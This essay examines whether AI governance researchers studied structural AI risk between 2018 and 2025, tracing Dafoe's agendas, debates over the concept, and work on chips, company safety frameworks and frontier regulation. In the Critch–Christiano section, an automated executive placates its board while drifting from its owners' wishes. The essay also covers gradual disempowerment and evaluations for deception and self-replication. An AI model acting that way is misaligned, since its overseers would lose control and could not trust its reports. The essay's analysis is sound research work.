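# Whether AI governance research took up structural risk, 2018 to 2025

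## What is structural risk, and what would count as taking it up?

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that come from how AI changes incentives and institutions, or from how incentives and institutions shape decisions about AI. Such harms can occur without anyone misusing a system or any system malfunctioning. Examples would include an arms race that neither side wanted and a labour market in which employers need people less and less.

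Two groups of researchers could have studied these harms. Technical safety researchers train, test and interpret models to make AI systems behave as intended. AI governance researchers study how norms, laws, policies and institutions shape AI. From 2018, governance researchers described structural risk as part of their field, notably the political scientist Allan Dafoe in a 2018 research agenda and a 2020 essay, and many technical researchers were content to leave it to them. Checking whether governance researchers then studied structural risk requires a definition precise enough to judge their work against, and people in the field disagree about whether the term has one.

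### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published in February 2019 on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At the time, people who wrote about AI risk commonly divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is harm from a person deliberately using AI unethically, such as a forger who makes a fake video of a politician. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road.

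Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to keep this division and add to it. They complained that both halves cover only the last link in a causal chain, the person who abused the tool or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on that link too, with ethical codes for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. They used the First World War to illustrate a longer chain. On one prominent reading of its origins, Europe's railways made the war more likely and larger, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. The article acknowledges that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that the railways were one.

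Structural risk can be identified by asking whether the danger would fall a good deal if the agent closest to the harm behaved differently, for example if a malicious user were less malicious or an engineer more careful. If it would, the older categories of misuse and accident are adequate. If the danger would stay roughly the same, the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

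AI and the structure in which people make decisions influence each other. The article's main example of AI changing that structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI could help a state find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines by collecting and processing data better. A government that feared for its arsenal would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have raised the risk of war even if the war itself involved no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that nobody yet knows how plausible this scenario is. They see a similar pressure in cyber operations, where states may break into each other's networks early for fear that others will do so first.

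Existing structures also shape what people do with AI. A self-driving Uber car killed someone in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but these pressures would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that reducing such risks takes regulation and liability law as well as technical work. The problem is harder between states, because no higher authority can impose rules on them.

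The article ends by calling for social scientists and historians to join a policy community made up mostly of machine learning experts, ethicists and specialists in other dual-use technologies. Its reason is that social scientists and historians spend their careers studying how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them. The article also calls for early work on shared norms and institutions.

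The article develops its security example much further than its economic one, which matters for what came later. It works through a full mechanism for nuclear stability, but labour displacement shares a single sentence with monopoly and the erosion of privacy, and the only mechanism given is that AI may make it more attractive to substitute capital for labour. Nothing in the definition favours the nuclear case.

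### Disputes over the category

Within three years the term was causing confusion among its proponents. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) noted that writers were using it for different things. They argued that structure is primarily a perspective that a researcher can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. It follows that one can sensibly ask how far incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would reduce it, but not what proportion of AI risk is structural or how much priority "structural risk" deserves as a whole.

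They still identified two groups of risk from this perspective. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second is risks that do not look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Some risks in each group overlap with accident or misuse, while others involve neither malice nor incompetence. In one such scenario, capable, well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay economically and militarily competitive.

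A reader replied that the Uber crash should not be called simply an accident, since the engineers had made a choice. Sam Clarke agreed, and had by then become less enthusiastic about the whole classification scheme. Clarke wrote that when things go wrong, the cause can be "malintent, incompetence, or the incentives", and is often a mixture. One could name each risk after the cause that mostly produced it, but Clarke thought "mostly" was too unclear and the extra layer of abstraction more confusing than useful.

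By contrast, the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the large majority of existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is structural in the way that climate change is. In Krueger's view, calling a catastrophe an accident makes it sound unforeseeable, when developers had taken an obvious risk too lightly. Calling it misuse suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger argued that most people are somewhat selfish and will trade a little of everyone's safety for a large private gain.

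The replies were mainly about blame. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or firm did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but replied that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them the other way. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the word "accident" at length but gave up the two-way split. He observed that if two countries each use AI to win a war and the fighting kills everyone, the systems did what their makers wanted and neither side has to be a bad actor.

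Most of this quarrel does not affect the 2019 idea, because the counterfactual test does not depend on who deserves blame. Shah himself later used a version of the test in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote. They define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. They warn that their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) overlap and do not cover everything.

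The same paper also requires the cause to unfold over a long enough period that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract it. The 2019 article does not require this. The requirement fits some of the paper's examples well, such as AI systems gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities. It fits a nuclear crisis only if the cause includes the years in which the arsenals became vulnerable but excludes the hours in which leaders panic. Readers who learned the term in 2019 could therefore reasonably picture different dangers from those who learned it in 2025.

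In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) tried to fix the category of structural risk by subdividing it into structural causes that precede an AI hazard, AI systems that set off wider changes, and feedback loops between the two, such as company rivalry and state rivalry intensifying each other. Kilian admits that it is hard to decide whether the structural causes or the AI systems came first, and the scheme is of limited help in sorting papers.

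The concept is therefore still useful as a test and as a label for cases in which neither malice nor carelessness explains much. It is not useful for counting research, because a claim that governance researchers did or did not study "structural risk" means little unless the risk is specified. Some recent work does specify risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists an AI race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, and separately lists conflict or collusion among AI systems whose incentives clash. Other work still uses the umbrella term. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, applies it to the harm that may follow when agents replace people on a large scale and act faster, more uniformly and without human participation. It describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far, but this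 assessment covers only agents.

### Strategic and slow risks

Strategic structural risk is the kind of structural risk that comes from rivalry between states or developers. Suppose two companies each believe the other is about to release a stronger model. Both cut their safety testing from three months to three weeks, though each would have kept the three months if it could have trusted the other to do the same.

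Slow structural risk builds up through many ordinary decisions, without a central contest or crisis. Suppose insurers, then banks, then local councils replace clerical staff with AI because it is cheaper. Each decision is sensible, and most are too small to report. After twenty years, the state collects much less of its revenue from wages, nobody fears a strike, and governments have less reason to care what working people want. The extreme form of this process, in which people lose control of firms, states and culture without any sudden takeover, is now called gradual disempowerment.

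The line between the two is not sharp, since the insurers also compete. A rough test is whether a truce between a few identifiable rivals would remove most of the danger. A truce would restore the three months of testing but do little about the clerks.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, uses the phrase "structural risk" for only some of the risks that fit the 2019 definition. The chapter sets out four clusters of extreme risk. It applies the phrase to a race that pushes parties to cut corners on safety, and extends the idea to anything of value that competition can erode, including privacy and equality. It puts the declining position of labour, and what this might do to democracy, in a different cluster, alongside polarisation and surveillance. Labour's decline is also structural by the 2019 definition, but a search for the phrase alone would miss it,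 so a fair account has to look for slow risks under other names.

### Who counts as a governance researcher

Defined broadly, AI governance research includes anyone who studies the rules and institutions around AI, such as lawyers who write about algorithmic discrimination, economists who study automation, and data protection scholars. Dafoe argued for this kind of broad and inclusive field, though he described its subject as how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI.

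The narrow sense covers the community that formed around that transition. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. They worked at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), DeepMind, OpenAI and the funder Open Philanthropy. This is one insider's estimate, and it counts people by motive, which outsiders cannot observe. A commenter on the post noted that very few staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group on Clarke's list, had this motive, though the group's work was useful to those who did. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas's later review for the Institute for Law & AI, describes a larger and looser community, many of whose members believe that shaping the effects of advanced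 AI is a top global priority. The review found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI.

Identifying the narrow field by subject and institution is more practical. "AI governance research" here means that narrow field, unless the wide sense is stated. This choice affects the answer because a risk that the narrow field ignored may have a large literature in labour economics. Sixty people also cannot study everything, so a lack of work on a topic in 2022 is weaker evidence of their priorities than it would be in a field of thousands.

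### Four tests of taking up a risk

Clarke arranged the field's work on a spectrum from foundational to applied: research on which goals to pursue, research on plans for reaching them, and then drafting, advocating and implementing policy. Building the field by training and hiring people is a separate activity alongside these. This arrangement suggests four tests, and passing one does not guarantee that a risk will pass the next.

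The easiest test is naming, which a risk passes if a research agenda or overview presents it as something the field ought to work on. Naming a risk takes only a sentence, so it is weak evidence that the field took it up any further.

Dedicated study is a stricter standard. It requires a paper or report that has the risk as its main subject and works out a mechanism, builds a model, gathers data or compares historical cases. A paragraph in a survey of all AI risks does not qualify. The 2019 article would not count as dedicated study of labour displacement.

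A standing programme means an organisation pays people to work on the risk for some years and expects them to continue. People often write single papers in spare months, and work on the subject stops when the author changes jobs. An organisation can also exaggerate its interest in a risk more easily than its staff and spending.

The last test is whether somebody has proposed a policy aimed at the risk and said who should do what, whether a tax authority, a regulator or a company board. Requiring that the policy be adopted would be too strict. In 2022, another commenter on Clarke's post doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone from first analysis to implementation. A rule that makes developers test their models for help with bioweapons may be a good rule, but it would not pass this test because it does nothing for the clerks or the tax base.

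## Who gave structural risk to governance researchers, and why?

Dafoe claimed structural risk for governance researchers in a 2018 research agenda and repeated the claim in 2020 and 2022. No person or institution assigned the subject to them. In 2021 a colleague of his urged technical researchers to work on it too, but several prominent ones explained why they thought technical effort did more good elsewhere.

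### The 2018 agenda

The abstract of Dafoe's agenda lists labour displacement, inequality, an oligopolistic world market and reinforced totalitarianism before any military danger, followed by shifts in national power, strategic instability and a race that sacrifices safety. Dafoe wrote most of the text but thanked dozens of people for comments, conversations and related work, including technical researchers such as Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and Chris Olah.

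Dafoe divided the work of making AI beneficial into technical AI safety and AI governance, and added in a footnote that one can treat the two as exclusive and exhaustive. If they are exhaustive, any problem that lacks a technical solution belongs to governance by default. He also described a "relatively neglected" class of systemic risks, which emerge from many competing and cooperating agents and involve neither accident nor misuse. Six months later, he and Zwetsloot called much the same thing structural risk. The division is less clean than the footnote suggests, because he also listed "emergent risks" among those that technical safety researchers should reduce.

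Dafoe bases his questions about labour on how AI increases inequality. Digital products cost almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve a whole market, and AI widens the range of products that firms can digitise. AI also displaces middle-class jobs, and the new jobs tend to pay less. As machines approach human ability, the share of national income that goes to wages shrinks. Capital is spread much less equally than the ability to work, so inequality rises. Dafoe asks researchers to measure and project these trends, and then to work out what the public will demand, which forms of government will keep their legitimacy and what governments could do. Some evidence of political effects was already available. One analysis of surveys from 17 European countries found that people in more automatable jobs gave more support to redistribution. Another study, of 15 European democracies, linked exposure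 to automation with support for nationalist and radical-right parties.

On oligopoly, he asks whether a few firms could capture most of the value of AI services worldwide, and how countries without such firms would respond. If the burden of retraining and redistribution falls on profitable companies, they may move to wherever taxes are lowest, and countries may compete to tax them least. He asks whether governments could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to prevent this, or whether AI companies depend too much on particular territories to leave.

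On totalitarianism, he names six factors that affect how liberal and democratic a government is and that AI could plausibly alter: control over wealth, and the technologies of surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. The passage on repression comes close to the later idea of gradual disempowerment. Dictators have needed officers and soldiers who would act against the public, and autonomous weapons could remove that need. AI could also strengthen citizens, for instance by letting a voter promise to support a third-party candidate only if 40% of the electorate agreed to do the same.

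Dafoe develops these questions very unevenly. He writes two sentences on inequality and forms of government, saying that a large literature exists and researchers should review it. He says international security may be the most important part of AI politics. He thinks research on political economy matters most while AI offers no strategic military benefit, because security concerns will probably dominate after that. He also leaves labour displacement out of his four sources of catastrophe: robust totalitarianism, great-power war, misaligned superhuman systems and the erosion of human values by competition.

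He describes the questions about domestic politics as generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, arrives within ten years. By his own figures, this should have mattered little. In the survey he relied on, the estimated chance of machines outperforming people at every task within a decade was about 10%, which left about a 90% chance that the domestic questions would remain fully relevant. The remark would matter more to researchers who expected AGI sooner.

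Dafoe did not think the slow risks were remote. Three months before the agenda came out, he argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that extreme risks could emerge even if AI research stopped and people merely added more data, sensors and computing power (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world...*). His first example was mass labour displacement, followed by global oligopoly, surveillance and robotic repression, and nuclear instability.

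In the same interview, however, he said that economists were already taking the subject seriously, and named Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones. When he listed economic projects for newcomers, he gave models of races and of technological development as examples. He advised people to choose problems by their background, interests and comparative advantage, and not to converge on the most important one. His own career shows how a subject can be neglected when people choose this way. He entered political science to study what AI would do to labour, and then "became distracted as it were" by great-power politics.

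### The case for a broad field

Dafoe gave his fullest reasons for defining the field so broadly in his 2020 essay, which distinguished three ways of picturing advanced AI. On the superintelligence perspective, the danger comes from one or a few AI agents far more capable than people. On the ecology perspective, the world fills with many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined a world of this kind, in which machine workers displace humans from the economy without any single moment of takeover. On the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even fairly mundane systems can change wages, surveillance, market structure and the military balance. Dafoe thought most economists and policy analysts held something close to this view.

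These perspectives lead to different priorities. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should focus on the groups most likely to build it and help them do so safely. Someone who expects AI to change society as the combustion engine did has to look much more widely. The engine brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change, none of which had an obvious culprit. Dafoe treated the perspectives as compatible and did not know which dynamics would prove critical, so he argued for a diverse portfolio of research. He wanted the field to be a metropolis with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking.

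He wrote the essay mainly for people concerned with the long-term future, and he observed that those most worried about existential risk often put the superintelligence perspective first. He guessed that this was because it describes novel, concrete and direct ways for humanity to lose all its power. He argued that indirect causes can matter just as much, just as policies against smoking may save more people from cancer than better chemotherapy. He then sketched five indirect pathways. In one, the world becomes more unequal, undemocratic and inhospitable to human labour, which could lock in bad values or leave governments less competent to handle other dangers. The others involve nuclear war, the bargains that keep peace between states, the effect of social media on democratic deliberation, and competition that erodes safety and other values.

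Another argument in the essay makes it harder to check whether the field followed through. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies in things other than the research itself, such as trained people, connections and credibility. He thought any detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, was almost certain to fail, but that the people who tried to write one would be better prepared to advise when the time came. On this view, a shortage of papers about labour and democracy would be less of a failing if the field was training people who understood the subject. But people mostly gain that understanding by doing research, and Dafoe accepted that most researchers should still concentrate on producing good work.

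The comments under the essay show how others understood the field's boundaries. One reader could not see what united its topics and guessed that AI governance was all the non-technical work that AI risk requires. A respondent called this basically a favourite definition, but admitted that negative definitions are not very satisfying. The 2018 footnote had defined the field in much the same way. A researcher from Cambridge wrote that governance researchers at two centres there would agree with much of Dafoe's framing of the risks. Others therefore shared at least some of his view, although Dafoe contributed to each of its main statements, including the 2019 article inviting social scientists to join in.

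Dafoe restated the claim in his 2022 handbook chapter, arguing that AI would transform economics, politics and society much as the industrial revolution had, so the field had to be "comparably expansive and ambitious". He also gave a reason to fear that people would lose influence. Human wellbeing and liberty rose after the industrial revolution, perhaps because machines made human labour more productive and states came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could reverse the trend if it replaces more labour than it complements, and if governments stop needing their citizens' support.

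This is the core of the later argument about gradual disempowerment, and Dafoe gave it part of one paragraph, in a short passage on what he called value erosion. He acknowledged there that his own discussion and the literature were mostly about catastrophic accidents. He said that the slower mechanisms needed much more work, and warned that they might not attract enough attention in time. His section on domestic conflicts covers social media moderation, algorithmic fairness and state surveillance, and he gives more space to competition between great powers. Four years after the agenda, he cited some recent work on how labour's decline might affect democracy, but he was still calling for most of the research to be done.

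### The technical researchers' reply

By 2021 at least one technical researcher was unhappy with this division of labour. Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or AI system being the cause. In the main story, a breakthrough lets companies automate management, and firms that adopt the software outcompete those that refuse it. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another because they negotiate faster, and further software replaces engineers and other workers. Goods become very cheap. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely placating them, and regulators can't keep up. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

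Critch retold the story twice, once with engineering automated before management and once with a different role for the banks, and it ended the same way both times. Competition keeps the process going whoever carries out each step. The story therefore meets the 2019 test for a structural cause, since better behaviour by any one company would change little. Critch himself mentioned structural risk in connection with a companion story about an automated war.

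He complained that it was mostly researchers in the humanities and social sciences who discovered and publicised such processes, while technical researchers who worried about extinction gave the processes too little attention. He wanted more of these technical researchers to take up multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by interacting, and related work on fairness, transparency and bargaining.

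Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the story lacked a crucial step. A company whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders. He asked why the shareholders in the story end up with nothing, and why, if oxygen were running short, systems that wanted to help their owners would put less effort into securing it than into building factories. Christiano concluded that the systems must have been misaligned in the ordinary sense. If single-single alignment worked well, meaning that each AI system did what one person or organisation wanted, the problem in the story would basically go away.

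Critch answered with the example of a company that has an automated chief executive. At first the executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. These meetings make the company slower than its competitors, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive, which follows its instructions throughout, may warn the directors that its decisions will drift away from what they want, but they tell it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

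Christiano did not accept that this executive was aligned. To him, a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they really want was a central example of what alignment researchers try to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned that small shortfalls compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. Their dispute is partly about words, but the directors also face a real difficulty. They want to keep control and stay in business, and may be unable to do both while their rivals race ahead. A better executive could tell them so honestly and propose a deal with the other companies, but it could not make those companies accept.

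The two also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to care for people. Christiano estimated that if the average savings rate is 99% and one person saves only 95%, spending the rest on human needs, that person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his case. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. But he worried about an earlier stage, in which a ruthless subculture gains a small advantage, others copy it to keep up, and nobody notices a change large enough to justify an emergency meeting.

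Carl Shulman, another participant, thought governments would step in, since the leading powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers, if leaders had them, would warn of the danger, and that a bargain was feasible because few powers would need to agree. He thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. Critch put the chance of extinction through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10% or more this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power or system.

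These replies are strong against Critch's story as he told it, but weaker against slow structural risk in general. Shulman's argument relies on leaders learning that they are about to die, and a gradual decline in workers' political influence gives them no such warning. Christiano's relies on shareholders receiving the proceeds, but an insurer with perfectly aligned systems can replace its clerks and pay its shareholders well while leaving the clerks with no bargaining power. Christiano called it an important complaint that the economic order serves owners and skilled workers better than the typical employee, but he considered this separate from why firms would fail their own shareholders. Even if he was right that alignment would resolve Critch's story, it would not follow that alignment protects people who own very little.

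### Which work is worth doing

Christiano agreed that humanity would handle almost any danger better if people more often reached mutually beneficial deals. But he expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to look much like coordination among people. He therefore thought it was generally more valuable to help existing people and institutions coordinate, and to study in detail the problems they already face, than to work on multi-agent learning or computational methods for combining many people's preferences. Shulman added that aligned AI systems could do that technical work once they were capable enough, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing AI. Critch replied that both men underestimated how much technical tools could help people and institutions cooperate.

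Rohin Shah also drafted an opinion on the story for his newsletter about alignment research. He thought that poor coordination and poor alignment each made the story much more plausible, and that largely fixing either would make it implausible. He guessed that which of the two problems a person worked on mattered less than which one interested them more. Other things being equal, he still thought that additional technical research at the time did more good on alignment. Critch warmly agreed about personal interest. He said that his real objection was to almost everyone concerned with existential risk working on alignment and almost nobody working on cooperation.

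There is a sensible case for dividing the labour this way. A person trained in machine learning will usually contribute more by improving how developers train models than by drafting a tax treaty, and the reverse may well be true of a political scientist. Dafoe's advice to newcomers in 2018 followed the same reasoning. But a division of labour only works if somebody does each job. Even if technical researchers are right to leave structural risk to governance researchers, it does not follow that governance researchers are working on it.

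Christiano, Shulman and Shah gave reasons for the next technical researcher to choose alignment over technical work on coordination. Their reasons don't show that anyone else was studying how states will raise revenue without wages to tax, or what happens to voters whose labour nobody needs. If nobody was, Christiano's view that work on existing institutions is valuable implies that the first few people to take up these questions could have done a great deal of good.

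Governance researchers could pass the work on in the same way. Dafoe had told Wiblin and Harris that economists were modelling growth, unemployment and labour displacement. Such models can estimate how many clerks lose their jobs and what happens to wages. It is mainly up to political scientists to study whether a government keeps listening to people whose taxes and labour it no longer needs. Dafoe said that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to found the subject important, but that some branches of the discipline had trouble with its methods, since nobody can run experiments on the future.

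It is fairer to say that Dafoe claimed the slow risks for governance and many technical researchers left them alone than that the risks were assigned by agreement. Governance researchers never accepted a list of duties, and Dafoe told readers in the preface to the agenda not to expect strong advice about what to prioritise. Not everyone on the technical side ignored these risks. One commenter on Critch's story had made everyone they mentored in alignment study it, while another thought it distracted from the bigger problem of AI systems that act as agents.

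In a weaker sense, governance researchers were given structural risk. Dafoe had defined two categories that together covered everything, and had listed the slow risks in the abstract of the governance agenda. Christiano had said that work on existing institutions was generally worth more than the technical alternative. A reader who trusted both would reasonably have concluded that slow structural risk was work for governance researchers. Labour displacement, inequality, oligopoly and totalitarianism had therefore all passed the naming test by August 2018, but the agenda committed nobody to studying them.

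## What did AI governance researchers mainly work on from 2018 to 2025?

Between 2018 and 2025, AI governance researchers mainly studied the rivalry between the United States and China, control over computer chips, the safety rules that AI companies set for themselves, regulation of the most capable models, and international agreements. These subjects became prominent in roughly that order. Most of them bear on strategic structural risk, because they deal with states or companies that don't trust each other. Very little of the work was about slow structural risk, although two overviews of the field from 2023 list it among the dangers.

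### Rivalry with China

A very large early grant funded research on national security. In January 2019, five months after Dafoe's agenda came out, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its director, Jason Matheny, had been an Assistant Director of National Intelligence and led IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Georgetown announced in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* that CSET would analyse what emerging technologies meant for national security.

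Open Philanthropy's original grant gave CSET $11 million a year from the start. GovAI spent about $6 million in 2024 and $12 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). By July 2022 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, and Open Philanthropy had added over $50 million to the original grant, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Clarke's 2022 guess of about 60 people in the field counted them by motive and left out most of CSET's staff. Counting by institution and subject instead almost doubles the field, and nearly all of the addition is security research.

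CSET's analysts studied each side's chips and AI talent. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), Khan, Mann and Peterson assessed how competitive different countries were in making chips. Later reports followed the effects of American export controls on China. One examined a new Huawei AI chip as a test of the controls, and another found that rules meant for AI chips had begun to restrict ordinary processors too. On talent, CSET studied where AI researchers train and settle, and how immigration rules affect this. Remco Zwetsloot, who had introduced the idea of structural risk with Dafoe, joined CSET and worked largely on talent.

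This research is useful to anyone who wants to understand an arms race, since it's hard to tell whether two countries are racing without knowing what each can build. But a survey of chip factories doesn't explain how rivalry could leave both countries worse off, and it is equally useful to an official who wants to win the race.

### Chips as a lever

Research on supply chains suggested that governments could regulate AI by controlling access to computing power, or compute. Developers can easily copy and hide data and algorithms, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which GovAI counts among its main publications of that year, argues that compute is a good point of intervention because governments can detect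 it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies can supply it. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, identifies the Dutch company ASML as the only producer of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *A summary of current work in AI governance* (2023), a LessWrong post by a research assistant in compute governance, called this the most influential decision in compute governance up to then. Compute governance was therefore among the first of the field's subjects to have a clear counterpart in policy. How much credit researchers deserve is harder to judge, because American officials had their own reasons to worry about China.

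Export controls leave a gap, because a company that cannot buy chips may still rent them from a data centre abroad. GovAI researchers therefore proposed that cloud providers verify who their large customers are, as banks must, and the US government was exploring the idea by early 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues studied the wider role these providers could play as intermediaries for regulators. A RAND working paper from the same year looked at mechanisms built into chips, which might let manufacturers export products that the controls would otherwise cover.

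Regulators can also use compute to decide which models deserve attention. They set a threshold for the computation used in training, and any model above it triggers extra duties for its developer. Heim and Koessler analysed the uses and limits of such thresholds. One weakness is that training becomes more efficient, so a developer can later reach the same ability with less compute and stay under the threshold. Another is that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which a threshold on training does not capture. In 2025 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher on GovAI's board, examined the consequences of this second trend for governance.

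The field was small enough that one person could matter a lot. Lennart Heim came to GovAI on a three-month fellowship with little experience, and GovAI says he was a leading figure in AI governance within two years. He wrote or co-wrote a large share of GovAI's papers on compute.

Sastry and colleagues warned that careless compute governance could invade privacy, damage economies and centralise power. Centralised power is itself a structural risk, since whoever decides who may use the chips gains power over everyone who needs them. Compute controls also do little to reduce slow structural risks. They affect who can train a powerful model, but they don't change an insurer's reasons for replacing its clerks with a model that is lawfully on the market.

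### The rules companies set for themselves

Researchers turned to AI companies partly because there were so few of them. In 2023, only about half a dozen could train the most advanced models, and governments regulated them very little. The LessWrong post concluded that a handful of conversations could influence most of the important decisions.

One early subject was publication norms, the customs that govern what researchers release and when. These became a practical question in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse. Advocates of caution hoped that publishing fewer details would leave fewer groups able to build dangerous systems. *A summary of current work in AI governance* counts this effort as a partial success because OpenAI kept many technical details of GPT-4 secret and DeepMind had cut back on major releases.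 But by then both companies also had strong commercial reasons for secrecy, so their secrecy is weak evidence that the effort worked.

Researchers then turned to how companies should test and release their models. In 2023 GovAI published a survey of experts from industry, universities and civil society on good practice at companies trying to build AGI. It found wide agreement on many measures, and 98% of respondents supported each of the most popular ones, which included red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Such a survey can show that the people asked agree on a measure, but not that the measure works.

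Model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, were still new in mid-2023, and the LessWrong post predicted a sharp rise in interest in them. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) was an influential early paper on the subject. Researchers proposed testing for capabilities such as cyberattack, deception, persuasion, helping to acquire weapons, and self-replication. Dafoe and Christiano both co-wrote the paper, so governance and technical researchers were by then collaborating closely, though on misuse and misaligned systems rather than the economic processes that Christiano had debated with Critch.

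Many developers promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, in which a company says which dangers it will test for, what level of risk would be unacceptable and how it will stay below that level. GovAI researchers wrote a rubric for grading the frameworks and argued that companies should have internal auditors who report to the board. They also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, shown in their template for cyber risk, the developer argues that a model is safe to release because it's too poor at hacking to add much to the danger, an argument that fails once models hack well.

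In 2025 GovAI set up a team to estimate how large such dangers are. The team's founder, Luca Righetti, modelled bioterrorism by lone attackers. He considered a case in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimated that the chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, with 12,000 more expected deaths annually. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reached similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain.

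These numbers are rough, but a regulator can use them to argue a case. Researchers can estimate them because the harm starts at an identifiable point, someone causes it, and the deaths can be counted. To make a similar estimate for the loss of workers' political influence, researchers would first need some agreement on what to measure.

One line of this work did address a structural problem. Some safety frameworks let a company relax its precautions if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model, on the reasoning that one more adds little risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams et al., 2025) studied these clauses and identified concerns with them. The clauses can create a strategic structural risk, because if every company has one, the least careful company can lower the standard for all the others without any of them breaking its own rules.

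Safety frameworks are less suited to slow structural risk because an evaluation examines one model at a time. Every system that replaces a clerk may pass, even if the systems together cause harm.

### Regulation of frontier models

Voluntary rules depend on companies' willingness to follow them, so many of the same researchers also worked on laws. They concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), to which several GovAI researchers contributed, proposed a process for setting safety standards, a requirement that developers register and report what they are building, and a means of enforcing the standards, possibly including licences. According to GovAI, witnesses cited the paper before both houses of the US Congress. Another 2023 report weighed the benefits of releasing powerful models openly, for anyone to download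 and modify, against the risk that nobody can recall them.

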